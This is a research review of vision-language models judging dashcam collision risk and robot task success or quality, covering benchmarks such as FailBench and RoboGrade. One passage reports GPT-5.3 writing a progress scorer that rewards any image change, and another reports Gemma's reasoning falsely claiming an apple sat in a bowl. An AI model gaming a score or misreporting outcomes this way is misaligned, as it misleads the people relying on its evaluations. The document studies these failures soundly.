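Cui and colleagues also used Nexar clips. Of the 12 models they compared, GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer commercial model, had the best accident-warning score. It scored 74.6 out of 100 when early warnings received credit and 56.4 when they received none. The same change lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 68.8 to 29.2, so many of its warnings came before the target time. The scoring is fairly lenient, since a correct warning that is five seconds off loses only 22% of its credit. A model that never warned scored zero on this task, which implies that it contains no harmless clips.

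VLAlert, the system in *Observe Before You Alert*, adds an "observe" option to "silent" and "alert". Once a second, it gives eight frames to a trained version of Qwen3-VL-4B and chooses one of the three. It samples the next frames from a long stretch of video after "silent" and from a short, recent stretch after "alert". After "observe", it uses a mixture of the two so that it can gather more evidence before disturbing the driver.

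Wang and colleagues compared VLAlert with other systems on 1,219 videos from four dashcam collections, including Nexar's. An alert counted as correct if it came in the five seconds before the event. Open-BADAS is the public version of a specialised collision predictor described in the next part.

| System | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Dangerous videos with an alert | Share of alerts that were correct |
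|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAlert | 0.689 | 0.648 | 88.4% | 18.8% |
| Open-BADAS | 0.610 | 0.581 | 88.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.568 | 0.554 | 71.2% | 17.3% |

More than four out of five alerts were wrong for every system in the table. The five-second rule may partly explain this. If people typically react 1.70 seconds before impact, there may be no visible danger in the first three of the five seconds, and a system that correctly stays silent then still loses points.

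The "observe" option seems to help only a little. When Wang and colleagues merged it with "silent", AUROC fell from 0.734 to 0.705, and merging it with "alert" lowered AUROC to 0.726. F1 hardly changed in either case. About 95% of the training examples for "observe" came from a single collection, so it is unclear how well the system learned when to wait in other kinds of footage.

VLAlert did better on 221 recordings in which a driver took control back from an assistance system. It gave an alert in the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of them, compared with 74.2% for Open-BADAS and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This is useful evidence because the label comes from the driver's reaction. However, a takeover shows only that the driver saw a reason to act, not that a crash would have followed.

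### General models and specialised collision predictors

Nexar's BADAS is a video network that outputs only the probability of a collision and doesn't process or write text. Goldshmidt and colleagues built the first version from V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, and trained it on 40,000 dashcam clips. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) expands the training set to 178,500 videos for BADAS-2.0. It also tests VLMs on the same data, both as released and after training on Nexar's footage.

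The Nexar test has 1,344 clips, half of which lead up to a collision or near-collision and stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before it. The score is average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks dangerous clips above harmless ones. Random ranking gives about 0.5. The other two columns show AUROC on older dashcam collections, DADA-2000 and DoTA.

| Model | Nexar, average precision | DADA-2000, AUROC | DoTA, AUROC |
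|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B, as released | 0.743 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as released | – | 0.828 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, as released | – | 0.805 | 0.709 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, trained | – | 0.930 | 0.882 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B, trained | 0.859 | 0.959 | 0.983 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.925 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 0.940 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

On Nexar's test, the specialised predictors clearly beat the VLM, even after it had trained on 479,214 short clips. On the older collections, training data seems to matter more than the type of model. The trained Cosmos model nearly matched BADAS-2.0 on DoTA and did much better than BADAS-1.0. But these collections are small. The DADA-2000 test has 75 crashes and 38 harmless clips, and the harmless clips are the opening seconds of crash videos.

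Nexar also made the main test and sells the winning product, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Wang and colleagues' result, in which VLAlert beat Open-BADAS, is independent of Nexar but has its own bias. Open-BADAS trained on only 1,500 videos and was designed to predict only collisions that involve the camera car. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that 40% to 92% of the crashes in the older collections involve only other vehicles. VLAlert's test appears to count those crashes too, so Open-BADAS loses points for not predicting them.

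The specialised predictors also have the advantage in false alarms and speed. BADAS-2.0 wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless clips on the Nexar test, down from 10.9% for BADAS-1.0. It takes about 0.034 seconds per prediction on a data-centre processor, whereas BADAS-1.0 took 2.5 seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds in the closing-gap example.

Average warning time is a misleading way to compare such systems because it includes only the events that a model detects. The largest BADAS-2.0 model warned before 91.3% of events and the smallest before 85.5%, but the largest model's average warning time was shorter (1.31 seconds versus 1.46) because it also caught dangers that develop late.

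### What does not carry over to robots

Vehicles are rigid and vary little in size, so a change in apparent width is a good guide to how fast one is approaching. Many of the objects that robots handle bend, roll or hang loosely, and the distances are far smaller. A gripper approaching a cup at 10 centimetres per second is only 15 centimetres away 1.5 seconds before contact, and the arm may hide most of that gap. Once the gripper is holding the cup, it can squeeze harder without any visible movement.

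Contact between cars is also always a failure, whereas a robot has to touch things to do its work, and time to collision falls to zero in every successful grasp. A judge of robot video must therefore do more than detect contact. It must decide whether the robot meant to touch the object and whether it did so too hard, and road footage provides no practice at either.

The road collections favour events that are easy to see. Gan and colleagues accepted only clips with a visible collision or near miss, enough footage beforehand and a visible aftermath. Zhao and colleagues used two VLMs to screen clips for dangers that were visible, predictable and avoidable, which removed about 70% of the candidates. Liu and colleagues collected their clips from social media, partly from channels that specialise in crashes. Robot failures are often much less dramatic, so a model that recognises highway pile-ups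 may still miss them.

The large gains from training may also be hard to repeat in robotics. Nexar could search millions of recorded drives for dangerous moments for BADAS-2.0. A laboratory with a new robot hand may have only a few hundred recordings, and failures may look different if it changes the hand, the camera or the task.

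## Recordings of real robot attempts

The usual question about a recording of a robot arm is whether the robot did what it was told to do. FailBench, the benchmark by Navasardyan and colleagues, tests thirteen VLM judges on this question across 2,197 attempts. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

### The fourteen sources

Most earlier tests of failure detection used recordings from a single project, with one robot, one camera position and one definition of failure. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, of which 12 are real and 2 are simulated. Each clip comes with the instruction given to the robot and the original collectors' judgment of whether it succeeded. The clips include 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and most of the rest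 are deliberate mistakes, scripted failures or edited versions of successful recordings.

The definition of failure varies between sources. In RH20T, a large collection of remotely controlled attempts, operators rated each recording from 0 to 9, and any rating of 2 or higher counts as a success. In BotFails, which contains deliberate mistakes in kitchen tasks, one abnormal frame makes the whole clip a failure, so a judge that labels such a clip a success because the robot recovered from its mistake would be marked wrong.

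Simulator labels can also conflict with the instruction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written robot programs, cites an analysis of failed episodes from a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the simulator's success test either included a condition missing from the instruction or contradicted the instruction. A judge given only the instruction can't account for a missing condition. Nobody has reported how many of FailBench's 600 simulated clips have this problem.

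### Scores on easy and hard sources

Judges that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. Two sources published only the first and last images of each attempt. The table gives balanced accuracy on six of the fourteen sources for the two best judges, along with the average of all thirteen judges.

| Source | Clips | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | All thirteen |
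|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSEMBLE: fitting parts on an assembly board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| RH20T: many everyday skills | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ArmnetBench: low-cost arms run by a policy | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| BridgeData V2: edited recordings | 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| PhAIL: moving items between bins | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoboFAC: deliberate mistakes | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
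| Mean of thirteen sources | | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

(The fourteenth source, REFLECT, has only failures, so it has no balanced accuracy.)

Scores vary greatly with the source of the recordings. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.95 on the deliberate mistakes in RoboFAC but 0.58 on assembly. A developer who tested it only on RoboFAC would overestimate how well it judges robot attempts in general.

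Gemini's lead over Gemma is less certain. Every source counts equally in the mean, whatever its size, and PhAIL has only 13 successes, so one wrong answer on a success changes the PhAIL score by almost 4 points. When Navasardyan and colleagues pooled all the clips, Gemma came first with 0.76 and Gemini had 0.74.

The thirteen judges ranked in almost the same order on the two simulated sources as on the real ones (rank correlation 0.95). This supports using simulation to compare judges, although the gaps between them were smaller there.

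### Visible motion and hidden contact

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the judges do well when the outcome is clear from which object moved, as when a red block ends up in the wrong bowl, and poorly when it depends on contact. For example, a gripper holding a bolt may differ from one merely surrounding it by only a few dozen pixels.

The assembly clips are the main evidence. No judge scored above 0.60 on them in the main comparison. With 124 clips, a score of 0.60 is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

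Navasardyan and colleagues based this explanation on a small share of the wrong answers, mostly Gemma's, which they read without a fixed procedure. They say that nothing in this part of their analysis has statistical support. They did not label the clips by the kind of evidence needed, so they could not directly compare accuracy on motion and contact.

The explanation only partly fits the scores by source. In half of the edited BridgeData failures the robot handles the wrong object, which should be easy to detect, but Gemini scored only 0.79 and Gemma 0.71, given just the first and last images. A third of the RoboFAC failures are grasping errors, which should be hard to detect, but that source has the highest scores. Assembly also differs from the other tasks in ways besides contact, since the parts are small and judging it may require knowledge of how they fit together.

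A controlled test gives better evidence that contact is difficult to judge. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm lower a cube towards a tray and stop while still holding it. This is a failure because the robot has to put the cube down and let go. Qwen3.8-27B was shown the final image from a low camera in front of the tray and asked whether the robot had succeeded. It wrongly answered "success" in none of the 160 cases where the bottom of the cube was above the tray's rim. When the cube was a few centimetres lower, with its bottom below the rim, the model gave that wrong answer in 148 of 160 cases. At that height, the rim can hide the gap under the cube.

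The hidden gap may not be the only problem. Guan and colleagues also asked several models separate questions about what the image showed, including whether the gripper still held the cube. Some models reported the grasp and accepted the attempt anyway. In a regression that predicted each model's verdicts from its answers, a reported grasp had almost no weight for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but counted strongly against success for Claude Opus 5.5. The regression shows only correlations, but it suggests that some models fail to use evidence they have reported.

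FailBench has no human score, so it can't show how many of the assembly clips a careful person could judge. On similar images, people do much better than VLMs. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on multiple-choice questions about pairs of images from real robot recordings. People answered 95.6% correctly, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 58.4%. The gap was smaller on the questions closest to judging success, which ask what task the robot carried out between the two images. On recordings from DROID, a collection from many laboratories, people scored 92.9% on these questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.3%. The models date from 2025, and none of the questions is specifically about contact.

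### Detectors trained to find failures

Five of the thirteen judges are specialists, general models fine-tuned on robot failures. All five scored below their base models, some slightly and others clearly.

| Specialist | General model it came from | Specialist's score | General model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
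| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to be meaningful, and FailSense's general model already scored at about chance. The other three losses, of 4 to 9 points, are more convincing.

Guardian's scores by source suggest that fine-tuning improved its accuracy on recordings from its own developers, but that the improvement didn't carry over to other sources. On its developers' two sources, out of fourteen, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, while its general model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the eleven other sources with a balanced accuracy, Guardian averaged 0.60 and the general model 0.64. On PhAIL, Guardian scored 0.50 and the general model 0.73.

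RoboFAC-7B has a different problem, which its published accuracy of 80.6% hides. The real-robot clips behind that figure include 960 failures and 244 successes, so a judge that always answers "failure" gets

960 / 1,204 = 79.7%

of them right. On FailBench's balanced selection from the same source, RoboFAC-7B flagged all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

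(30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53.

Navasardyan and colleagues then applied these two rates to the original mix of clips:

(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 81.1%.

This is within half a point of the published figure. RoboFAC-7B had apparently learned little more than to answer "failure", which scored well because the test contained few successes. The general model it was built from scored 0.68 on the same 60 clips, better than RoboFAC-7B, even though the clips came from RoboFAC-7B's own source.

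ViFailback's published test is similarly imbalanced, with 445 failures among 500 clips. Answering "failure" for every clip would score 89.0%, one point below the 90.0% published for Qwen3-VL-8B without fine-tuning.

Training on a wider mix of recordings seems to avoid the loss, but has not yet improved accuracy on unfamiliar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 episodes from many robots and laboratories. To limit forgetting, the training penalised the model for moving too far from its original answers on some of the data. On new recordings from a set-up included in the training, balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. On two tasks left out of the training, it rose only from 91.3% to 92.5%, a difference of one clip out of 80. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it went from 79.4% to 78.2%.

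Fine-tuning therefore makes sense for a developer who will use the judge on the same robot and camera. The gain Qi and colleagues got from training on warehouse failures is consistent with this. None of these studies shows that fine-tuning makes a better judge for someone else's robot.

### A lean towards "success"

In one REFLECT clip, a robot is supposed to put an apple in a bowl. The apple falls from the gripper after about 63 seconds and does not appear in any later frame, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B answered "success". In the part of its written reasoning meant to check the result, it wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

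Navasardyan and colleagues found other cases in which Gemma's output gave the right reason to doubt success, but its verdict didn't reflect that doubt. In one case, the output included the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge, but Gemma rated the attempt a success without answering it. Gemma also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The researchers conclude that the model rates an attempt a success unless there is proof of failure.

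Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one, so short reasoning does not explain these mistakes. The longer reasoning may not have caused them either, since a model may write more about difficult clips.

The reading of Gemma's reasoning was part of the same informal inspection, and FailBench's own numbers complicate it. Navasardyan and colleagues do not report how often each judge wrongly passed a failure or rejected a success, but they do report how much the judges' errors overlap. RoboFAC-7B flags almost everything, so nearly all of its errors are rejected successes. A judge whose errors overlap heavily with RoboFAC-7B's must also reject many successes. Combining these overlaps with the pooled scores gives rough estimates for the two best judges:

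| Judge | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 36% | About 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B | About 15% | About a third |

The same calculation with HY-Embodied-0.5, a robotics model that judges most failed attempts successful, gives nearly the same estimates. Gemini 3 Flash is clearly biased towards success and also recognised only 12 of the 30 REFLECT failures. Gemma's reasoning first suggested this bias, but Gemma seems to have mistaken successes for failures more often than the reverse. Its reasoning on the apple clip shows how a model can mistake a failure for a success, but doesn't show which error Gemma usually makes.

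Other researchers have found the same bias when they ask a model for a progress score instead of a verdict. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a short program that gave higher scores the more the image changed, so any movement counted as progress. Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias and suggest that naming the task leads a model to interpret whatever happens as progress towards it.

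Their remedy is to keep the task out of the first step:

1. The VLM uses the instruction and video to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate call, without the instruction, it describes what the robot does with those objects.
3. In a third call, it gets the instruction and the description, states what success would look like, and scores the description against that.

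Memmel and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash directly scored 0.486. Having the model first state what success looks like raised this to 0.561. Then hiding the task from the model while it wrote the description lowered the score to 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.626, so hiding the task helped only when the model also had the list.

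The method also works with stronger models, scoring 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon. But the final score depends entirely on a written description, so the last step can't correct a mistake in it, such as "holds" when the gripper only surrounds a bolt. Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances and positions are hard to put into words, so the method probably won't solve the assembly clips.

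### Cropping to the region that matters

Another remedy is to remove irrelevant parts of the image. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a VLM four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw one rectangle around the region needed to judge the outcome. Software then cropped the video to that rectangle, and the judge answered the usual question. They did not crop images from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist.

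With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 answers and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 in 2,166 clips. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for an extra model call. About half of it (32 clips) came from one simulated source, SimplerEnv, where the score rose by almost 11 points. Without that source, the mean would have risen by about 1.7 points instead of 2.3. On PhAIL and the edited BridgeData clips, cropping lowered the score by about 4 points.

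The quality of the rectangle matters. When Gemma judged the clips, its own rectangles raised the mean from 0.768 to 0.775, while Gemini's raised it to 0.787. The gain seems to come from removing distractions, since blacking out everything outside Gemini's rectangle worked almost as well as cropping (0.784). Enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame gave only 0.774, though it should have helped most if the main problem were that small details get too few visual tokens.

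Cropping helped little on assembly. It raised Gemini's score from 0.567 to 0.591, correcting 12 answers but making 9 correct ones wrong. Gemma scored 0.652 with the rest of the frame blacked out, the highest assembly score in any of the FailBench runs, but it still misjudged about a third of the clips.

Combining judges did not help much either. A majority vote of the three best scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

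### Why an attempt failed

A yes-or-no verdict can be right for the wrong reason. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, asked models to say what had happened as well. Their recordings come from a simulator, where three policies tried to pick up one object from a cluttered surface. The researchers sorted 611 rollouts by hand into five outcomes:

- no contact with any object that the robot could grasp
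- contact with the wrong object
- failure because the robot hit a neighbouring object on the way
- contact with the right object but a failed grasp
- success

Each model received a picture with the target marked, followed by eight frames from the rollout. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and always giving the most common answer (no contact) would be right 29%. Across the three policies, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 averaged 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.2%, GPT-5.4 46.0% and Molmo2 28.2%. The highest score on any one policy's rollouts was 63.1%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

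The two leading models had almost the same accuracy but made very different errors. The table shows how often each one judged the outcome correctly and how often it answered "success".

| What happened | Rollouts | Gemini 3.1 Pro: right | Gemini 3.1 Pro: "success" | Robotics-ER 1.6: right | Robotics-ER 1.6: "success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 177 | 49% | 12% | 55% | 0% |
| Wrong object | 157 | 80% | 6% | 66% | 1% |
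| Hit a neighbouring object | 26 | 4% | 38% | 12% | 0% |
| Failed grasp | 159 | 14% | 47% | 62% | 5% |
| Success | 92 | 84% | 84% | 13% | 13% |

Both models often reported contact where there was none. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90 of the 177 rollouts without contact, and in 22 of those it answered that the robot had picked up the target. Models made the opposite error on the current-state task in TouchSafeBench, the simulated collision test, where they missed most contacts. One possible reason is that the robot in TouchSafeBench was moving around a home, while here the prompt is about grasping and the gripper is close to several objects.

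The wording of the options may have caused some of the errors. Rollouts without contact were labeled "No grasp attempt", but a robot that closes its gripper on empty air next to the target has attempted a grasp. A model could reasonably choose "grasping failure" and be marked wrong. This could explain some of Robotics-ER 1.6's errors, but not the 59 rollouts in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported contact with the wrong object.

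The models differ widely when the five outcomes are reduced to success or failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 84% of successes and mistook 22% of failures for successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Robotics-ER 1.6 mistook fewer than 2% of failures for successes but recognised only 13% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.56. It labelled most of the successes as failed grasps. This result is surprising because Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection among the model's specialities.

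The recordings may have contributed, because the simulator ended each rollout as soon as the robot had lifted the target. The last frame may therefore show the object barely off the surface, which a strict judge could easily mistake for an unfinished grasp. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted most of the same clips, so the evidence was apparently enough for a more lenient judge.

Guru and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.2% at the low setting, 47.1% at medium and 47.9% at high. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that more reasoning helps, which is consistent with the finding that Gemma reasoned longer before its wrong answers.

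### Newer models

FailBench's panel does not include the strongest models of late 2026, but Chen tested some of them on two sets of recordings that share some sources with FailBench's. The first set is from ArmnetBench. The second is from a collection of recordings of unfamiliar laboratories and robots, released with Robometer, a model that scores robot attempts. Each commercial model received only four frames from one camera. The scores are balanced accuracies in percent.

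| Judge | ArmnetBench (268 clips) | Unfamiliar laboratories (459 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

The ArmnetBench scores are far above the 71% and 78% that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma reached on FailBench's clips from the same project. Newer models are probably better, but the clips also differ. FailBench used only attempts by the most successful of the project's seven policies, while Chen used attempts by all seven, and the weaker policies may fail in more obvious ways.

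The results on the other set are less encouraging. Even the best of the three models was wrong about a fifth of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash had already scored 83% on FailBench's selection from the same collection. That selection was probably easier, because it left out partly completed attempts and footage from a moving camera, and FailBench gave the judges video instead of four frames. Testing the newest models on FailBench would show how much they have improved.

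Google's newer robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, detects success from video instead of still images, and Hansen and Xu report that it does so more accurately than competing models. It was less reliable at estimating progress on a task, choosing the correct one of five levels 57.4% of the time.

### Clips and robots left out

FailBench leaves out many of the attempts that are hardest to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues removed attempts called suboptimal by ArmnetBench's operators, labelled as partial progress in Robometer, or rated just short of complete in RoboReward. This makes the labels cleaner, but a judge used in a laboratory would still have to assess such attempts.

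Recordings that do not clearly show whether the robot succeeded may be common. Chen had one person label 200 public recordings, each from a different dataset, and 65 were unclear in this way. On the other 135, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were right 93% to 94% of the time. The 65 unclear recordings have no correct answer to score against, but a model that must answer "success" or "failure" will still choose one. Letting the model answer "cannot tell" and sending those recordings to a person would be safer, but neither study tested this.

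FailBench also covers a narrow range of robots. Every source uses tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers, and only 98 clips show two arms working together. The benchmark has no humanoids, mobile robots or multi-fingered hands. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, which could reveal whether a peg had clicked into place, but the judges received only images and the instruction.

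## Expert grades for how well a task was done

Suppose two robots each put a cup on a shelf. The first picks up the cup and sets it down in five seconds. The second bumps the shelf, drops the cup back on the table, misses twice when trying to pick it up again, and finishes after ten seconds. Both succeeded, so a pass-or-fail judge should give them the same verdict.

To score how well a task was done, someone has to decide which flaws count and how much each one lowers the score. No sensor measures quality directly, so the ground truth is either people's opinions or a formula fitted to them.

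### RoboGrade's score from 0 to 5

*RoboGrade*, which comes from the group behind FailBench, uses a formula. It covers 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources, with 15 kinds of robot and 729 groups of tasks. Each recording has five labels:

- completion: whether the robot achieved the goal in the instruction
- progress: the share of the task's milestones, such as lifting or placing an object, that the robot reached
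- harm: none, minor or severe, according to the worst event
- retries: how often the robot made a new attempt at a step it had already tried
- recoverability: whether a robot that did not finish could still do so without a person's help

The robots completed the task in 58% of the recordings, but 38.9% of those successes included some harm, a retry or both. In 90.7% of the failures, the robot could still have finished the task from where it stopped.

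The score combines the labels as follows:

score = base − harm penalty − retry penalty − unrecoverable penalty

The base score is 5 for a completed task and 4p for an incomplete one, where p is the share of milestones reached. Minor harm lowers the score by 0.5 points and severe harm by 2. One or two retries lower it by 0.5, and three or more by 1. An unrecoverable failure lowers it by another point. The minimum score is 1 if the robot completed the task or reached any milestone, and 0 otherwise.

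The tidy cup rollout scores 5. The clumsy one has minor harm and three retries (two misses and the attempt that worked), so it scores

5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5.

Only the worst harm counts, so dropping the cup after bumping the shelf doesn't lower the robot's score any further. The extra five seconds don't lower it either, because the formula doesn't include time.

An example from the paper shows how the formula treats failures. A robot has to place three rings, with one milestone for picking up each ring and another for placing it. It picks up all three but drops the last, so it reaches five of the six milestones and p is 5/6. If the dropped ring lands within reach, the score is 4 × 5/6 − 0.5 = 2.83. If it falls off the table, the result is 4 × 5/6 − 2 − 1 = 0.33, which is raised to the minimum score of 1. The deduction is larger in the second case because the fall counts as both severe harm and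 an unrecoverable failure.

These weights are value judgements. A robot that completes its task but breaks something scores 3, the same as a robot that puts a remote control in a drawer and harmlessly leaves the drawer open. Many owners would not consider these equally good. The researchers tuned the weights using human feedback on a sample of rollouts, and say safety-critical uses may need different ones.

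### Agreement with human preferences

To test the formula, two reviewers who had not helped set the weights compared 200 pairs of rollouts of the same task. The formula matched their preferences 80% of the time on average, and the reviewers agreed with each other 88% of the time. In some of the disagreements with the formula, the reviewer had overlooked a brief retry or harmful event. The reviewers also mentioned speed as a reason for their choices, but the formula reflects speed only when the faster robot also needed fewer retries.

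The researchers also compared the formula's scores with judgements from RoboArena, where people compare pairs of robot policies on real tasks. When one robot had succeeded and the other had failed, the formula agreed with the evaluators 91% of the time. When the evaluators had called two successes equal, the formula gave them equal scores in only 35% of cases, compared with 83% for a score based on progress alone. But when the evaluators preferred one of two successes with the same progress score, the penalties raised agreement from 20% to 70%. People apparently often ignore a small bump or a single retry, so a half-point difference between two successes is weak evidence that anyone would prefer the higher-scoring one.

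In a smaller test, one reviewer ranked 10 to 15 rollouts for each of three tasks. The formula's rank correlation with the reviewer's ranking averaged 0.86 overall, but only 0.50 among successes and 0.34 among failures. The reviewer always ranked successes above failures, which accounts for much of the 0.86. Among successes, counting retries alone gave a correlation of 0.78, so the harm penalty seems to have made the formula worse at predicting this reviewer's preferences. These rough numbers from one person suggest that repeated attempts bother people more than minor bumps do.

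### How VLMs did on each part of the score

Eleven VLMs judged all 2,301 recordings, and the table shows results for five of the models. "Exact score" is the percentage of recordings for which the model's answers produced exactly the right score. The other columns give balanced accuracy, also in percent.

| Judge | Exact score | Completion | Milestones | Harm | Retries | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
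| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.8 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.8 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 51.9 | 52.8 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 52.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 38.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 38.1 | 33.0 | 17.1 |

Guessing would score 50% on completion and 33% on harm. A judge that called every recording a flawless success would get the exact score right about 35% of the time, since 58% of the recordings are successes and 61.1% of those have no harm or retries. Cosmos-Reason2-32B barely beats that rate, while Claude clearly exceeds it, with scores that were off by only 0.49 points on average.

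The models were much better at judging what the robot achieved than how well it carried out the task. Claude recognised only 34.1% of the rollouts with three or more retries, the same share as for severe harm. There were 279 such rollouts, and the five judges with the smallest average errors were all wrong on the same 141. Jev 1.14, a commercial model, identified 63 of the 64 from PhAIL, the bin-picking collection, but only 4 of the 215 from other sources. It may have learned little more than that robots moving many objects between bins tend to need several attempts.

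As with harm, a judge had to give the time of each retry to within about three seconds. Claude found 49.2% of the retries, and 68.9% of the retries it reported were real. Jev found almost as many (47.1%), but only 27.4% of the retries it reported were real.

Recoverability scores are low partly because a judge that wrongly marks the task as finished will then answer that recoverability does not apply. On the failures Claude recognised, its balanced accuracy on recoverability was 86.7%, compared with 65.3% overall.

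The open-weight models did nearly as well. Qwen3.8-27B had a slightly smaller average error than Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.71 points compared with 0.72), though Gemini got more scores exactly right. The comparison also depends on the input, since Claude received 32 frames per camera, Gemini received one frame per second and Qwen received two frames per second.

Some errors may be in the reference labels. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted them, so OpenAI's models were not among the judges. When people checked 400 recordings that had raised no warning signs, they changed at least one label in 10% of them. If the unchecked recordings are similar, more than 100 of them contain a mistake. The reviewers could also see the model's draft, which may have made them less likely to disagree with it.

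### Ten experts and a scale from 1 to 10

In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked people for grades directly. Their collection has more than 13,000 recordings of real robot arms, controlled either by policies or remotely by people. Ten experts each graded more than 6,000 of these from 1 to 10, and the average became the label. They considered completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency, so the clumsy cup rollout can get a lower grade for taking twice as long.

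The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's grades and those of the other nine. But the experts were told whether each robot had succeeded, and 37.4% of the recordings were failures. Some of the agreement therefore comes from everyone giving failures low grades. Agreement on successes alone would be a better measure of whether people share a sense of quality.

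Liu and colleagues also built a second label from measurements. Experts ranked small batches of videos, and the researchers computed a weighted average of indicators such as smoothness and time, with penalties for failures and visible collisions. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate weights and keeps the best, to find the weights whose ranking came closest to the experts'. On recordings held out from this fitting, they compared several labels with the experts' average grades:

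| Label | Rank correlation with expert grades |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Measurements with weights set by hand | 0.78 |
| Measurements with fitted weights | 0.90 |
| One expert against the other nine | 0.91 |

The fitted formula predicts the average grade about as well as an individual expert does. This is useful because the formula is easy to apply and shows why a rollout lost points. It still needs success and collision labels from a person or another system.

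Small VLMs could not usefully predict these grades without being trained on them. The next table shows each model's rank correlation with the two labels. The last column shows how often each model could tell whether a person or a policy controlled the robot.

| Model | Expert grades | Fitted formula | Person or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B, untrained | 0.01 | 0.02 | 46.6% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, trained | 0.41 | 0.39 | 83.9% |
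| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 0.62 | 0.64 | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 0.78 | 0.82 | 96.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, trained | 0.80 | 0.81 | 94.9% |
| AutoEval-S | 0.81 | 0.84 | 99.1% |

(The last column is from the models trained on expert grades, apart from the untrained one.)

In the test with the fitted formula, the untrained InternVL model was right about success in 62.3% of recordings and had an F1 of 76.8%. Those are the scores of a judge that answers "success" every time:

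2 × 0.623 × 1 / (0.623 + 1) = 0.768.

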